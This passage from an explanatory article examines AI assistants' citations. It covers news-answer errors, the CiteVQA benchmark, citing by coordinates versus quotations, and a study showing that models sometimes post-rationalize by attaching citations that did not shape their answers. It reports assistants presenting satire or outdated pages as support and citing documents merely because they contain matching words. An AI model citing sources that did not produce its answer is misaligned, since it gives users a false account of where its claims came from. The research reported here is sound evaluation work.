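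In other cases the answer was wrong even though the cited page was correct. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page that had the correct information. This is a type D answer, which a reward for support would discourage.

The same false claim can also come with very different sourcing. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but a month later three assistants still named him as the current pope:

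- **ChatGPT** supported part of its answer with Wikipedia's article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question.
- **Copilot** cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis, and gave the date of his death in the same answer.
- **Gemini** cited nothing and suggested searching the website of the Dutch broadcaster NOS.

A truth score would treat these three answers alike. A support score would reject ChatGPT's citation and Gemini's lack of one, and its verdict on Copilot would depend on the wording of the article. (An article that gives a date of death is poor support for calling somebody the current pope.)

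Satire causes a similar problem to slogans and novels, which GopherCite had quoted as fact. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini based much of its answer on a comedy segment from the station and presented the jokes as reporting. The segment contained roughly what Gemini attributed to it, apart from some altered words in a quotation, so raters checking the answer against the transcript would have missed the main problem unless they knew the programme was satirical. Gemini also linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

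Questions about changing facts were the hardest, which is consistent with old pages being part of the cause. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish journalists noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading story. Each sentence in such a story could have a supporting source even though the story as a whole was wrong.

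Rewards for recent evidence target this failure. The assistants also refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round.

### Right answers that point to the wrong evidence

News answers are hard to score because the facts keep changing. A test on a fixed set of documents avoids that problem and can measure much more precisely how often claims are true but unsupported by their citations.

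In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a test at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents in English and Chinese, which average about 41 pages and cover subjects such as finance, medicine and law. A model receives images of the pages and must answer the question and give the coordinates of a box around each piece of evidence, such as a paragraph, table or figure.

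AI models also wrote the questions and selected the evidence. The program hid each piece of evidence in turn and counted it as crucial if a model could no longer answer correctly without it. Ma and colleagues dropped questions that a large Qwen model could answer without any document. Experts who checked 200 of the remaining questions rated the stored answers 4.43 out of 5 on average and the evidence 4.91.

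The test produces three scores for each response:

- **Answer:** a judge model compares the answer with the stored one and gives it 0 to 5 points.
- **Relevance:** the judge looks at the areas inside the model's boxes and gives 0 to 5 points for how well they support the answer.
- **Recall:** a program calculates the share of crucial pieces that the model found. A box counts if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

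A response passes the strict test if

answer ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

The relevance score gives credit for good evidence that isn't on the list. Ma and colleagues tested 20 models, including these five. The answer score is an average on a scale of 100, so it isn't the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Average answer score | Crucial pages cited | Passed strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
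| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1% | 7.5% |

The first three models score almost the same on answers, but Gemini passes the strict test more than four times as often as Qwen3.6-Plus. Comparing their answers alone would not reveal this difference in citation quality.

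One of the questions asks for the hourly rates of two roles if a contract is extended year by year. GPT-5.4 gave every rate correctly, starting at $170 for the technical lead, but its box surrounded a different price table that gave $145. The answer would have received full marks under a reward based on the final answer, even though a reader who checked the citation would have thought it was wrong.

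Ma and colleagues attribute only 1 to 5% of the failures, depending on the model, to cases where the model put a box on the right evidence but got its edges wrong. In another 35 to 52%, the answer was right but the model cited the wrong page or the wrong item on the page, or gave no box. In the remaining failures, the answer was wrong.

The table does not compare companies on equal terms, because Gemini read the PDF files directly and GPT-5.4 received full-size page images, while most open models received smaller ones. Image size matters a lot for this task. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8, but its pass rate fell by nearly half, from 22.5% to 11.8%.

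CiteVQA also can't detect supported falsehoods, because it defines the right answer as the one in the document. The judge has instructions not to use outside knowledge. If one of the PDFs were NASA's old page about Saturn, the stored answer would be 274 moons, and a model that repeated it would pass.

Finding the right evidence seems to help models answer correctly. When a question came with several documents but only one was needed, giving Qwen3-VL-8B just that document raised its answer score from 53.3 to 66.7. This fits the C-GRPO results, in which a reward for evidence made search agents more accurate. But in the Qwen experiment, Ma and colleagues picked out the document for the model, so the result doesn't show that training the model to cite better would have the same effect.

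### How much of the gap is the citation format

A model might be able to locate its evidence without being able to give the coordinates of a box around it. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested this on 719 of the CiteVQA questions. They asked six open models for coordinates in one condition and for word-for-word quotations in the other. A separate program then matched each quotation to the most similar block of the document.

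The table gives the share of good answers (at least 4 out of 5) that failed the strict test because of their evidence.

| Model | With coordinates | With quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 92.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.1% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.9% | 48.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.1% | 38.6% |

Five of the six models answered about as well in both conditions, so the format accounts for much of the failure that CiteVQA found in open models. Liu and colleagues describe citing by coordinates as "merely unlearned" by these models, since Gemini does it well. That seems right, and it means a model can give good answers without having learned to cite in the way a test requires.

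Even with quotations, about 40% or more of good answers lacked adequate evidence. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B is high partly because only 49% of its responses included a usable citation.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,584 other questions, with a reward they have published. This makes theirs the only one of these studies that can link a change in citations to a known reward. A judge model scores the answer (a), the relevance of the evidence (e₁) and how completely the evidence covers the answer (e₂), each from 0 to 5:

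reward = (a / 5) × (e₁ + e₂) / 10

This reward multiplies truth and support, as C-GRPO does, but without C-GRPO's guaranteed credit for a correct answer. If the judge scores the old NASA page 0 as evidence for 293 moons, answer C gets 0, compared with 0.7 under C-GRPO. Answer B also gets 0 because its number is wrong. So when a search finds only the old page, this reward doesn't teach the model to prefer either answer.

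After training, the share of good answers without adequate evidence fell from 41.2% to 28.4%, and the average answer score rose from 53.4 to 60.4. The reward covers both answers and evidence, so either part may have improved the answers.

Some of the improvement came from citing more. Citations per response rose from 2.1 to 4.6, while the share that matched a listed piece of evidence fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When Liu and colleagues cut the citations back to the original number, the trained model no longer found more of the crucial evidence than it had before training. Still, a separate judge rated the evidence as more relevant overall, so the extra citations weren't just padding. This was a single training run on one model, and a second could turn out differently.

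In one of their control experiments, they ignored the models' quotations and searched the document using the question and the model's finished answer. For three of the six models, this search found more of the crucial evidence than the model's own quotations had. This raises a different doubt about citations, because a program can find a good source for an answer without any information about where the answer came from.

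### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

A language model might do the same thing. It could recall an answer from training, look through the retrieved pages for one that agrees, and cite it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their definition, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

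1. The cited document is among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document had a causal effect on the claim.

A post-rationalized citation can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that contains that fact. The answer gets full marks for truth and support. The sentence and citation would have been the same if the model had taken the fact from the page.

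Researchers can't use either score to tell the two models apart, because both scores are based only on the finished answer, while faithfulness depends on how the model produced it. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change what the model reads and check whether its answer changes.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. The model writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. The researchers gave it questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each, and took short cited phrases from its answers. They added each phrase to the end of another document and ran the question again.

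In one example, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two sources. Wallat and colleagues then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. On the second run, the model cited the same two sources and the Nixon passage.

They tried three kinds of document, and counted only the cases where the model repeated the original phrase:

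| Document that received the phrase | Phrase repeated | Altered document cited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random document from another question | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant document the model had not cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Document it had cited for something else | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited in the most successful version of the trick, not an estimate of how many citations are unfaithful in normal use.

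Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered documents contained enough information to answer the question. When the model had cited an altered document, they reran it with only that document. It produced the original phrase 14 to 21% of the time, compared with 30 to 43% when given documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably didn't contain the claim. But 30 to 43% is surprisingly low, which could mean that many of the original citations were unfaithful too, or that the model's wording changes easily from one run to the next.

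The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ sometimes cites a document because it contains the right words, but weaker evidence that the model answered from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model could have taken the answer from one of the original sources and then added a citation to the Nixon passage because the name matched.

The rate also seems to depend heavily on the model and the setup. Khan and Bhuyan's similar trick worked on only about one sentence in seven. Cohere's training reward isn't public, so we can't tell from this result whether training made Command R+ cite this way.

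A more direct test would change the fact in the cited page. If the German page on Saturn were edited to give 250 moons and the model still answered 293, the page might never have affected its answer. Wallat and colleagues propose sensitivity to such changes as a condition for faithfulness but leave the test to future work, because an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. The model might have relied on the page at first, then switched to its memory or another source because the new number was implausible. Researchers would need to see more of the model's internal process to know whether it had used the page.

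The difference matters most when facts change. A model that takes its count of Saturn's moons from the German page will give the new number as soon as the page is updated. If a model instead generates 293 from memory and then looks for a matching page, it will get full marks today, but after the next discovery it may keep giving 293 and citing an old page that agrees, which would turn an unfaithful A answer into a B answer.

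Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as its source. The citation rewards discussed earlier would discourage this. Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, a sentence written from memory loses 0.2 without a citation and gains 0.4 with a matching page attached.
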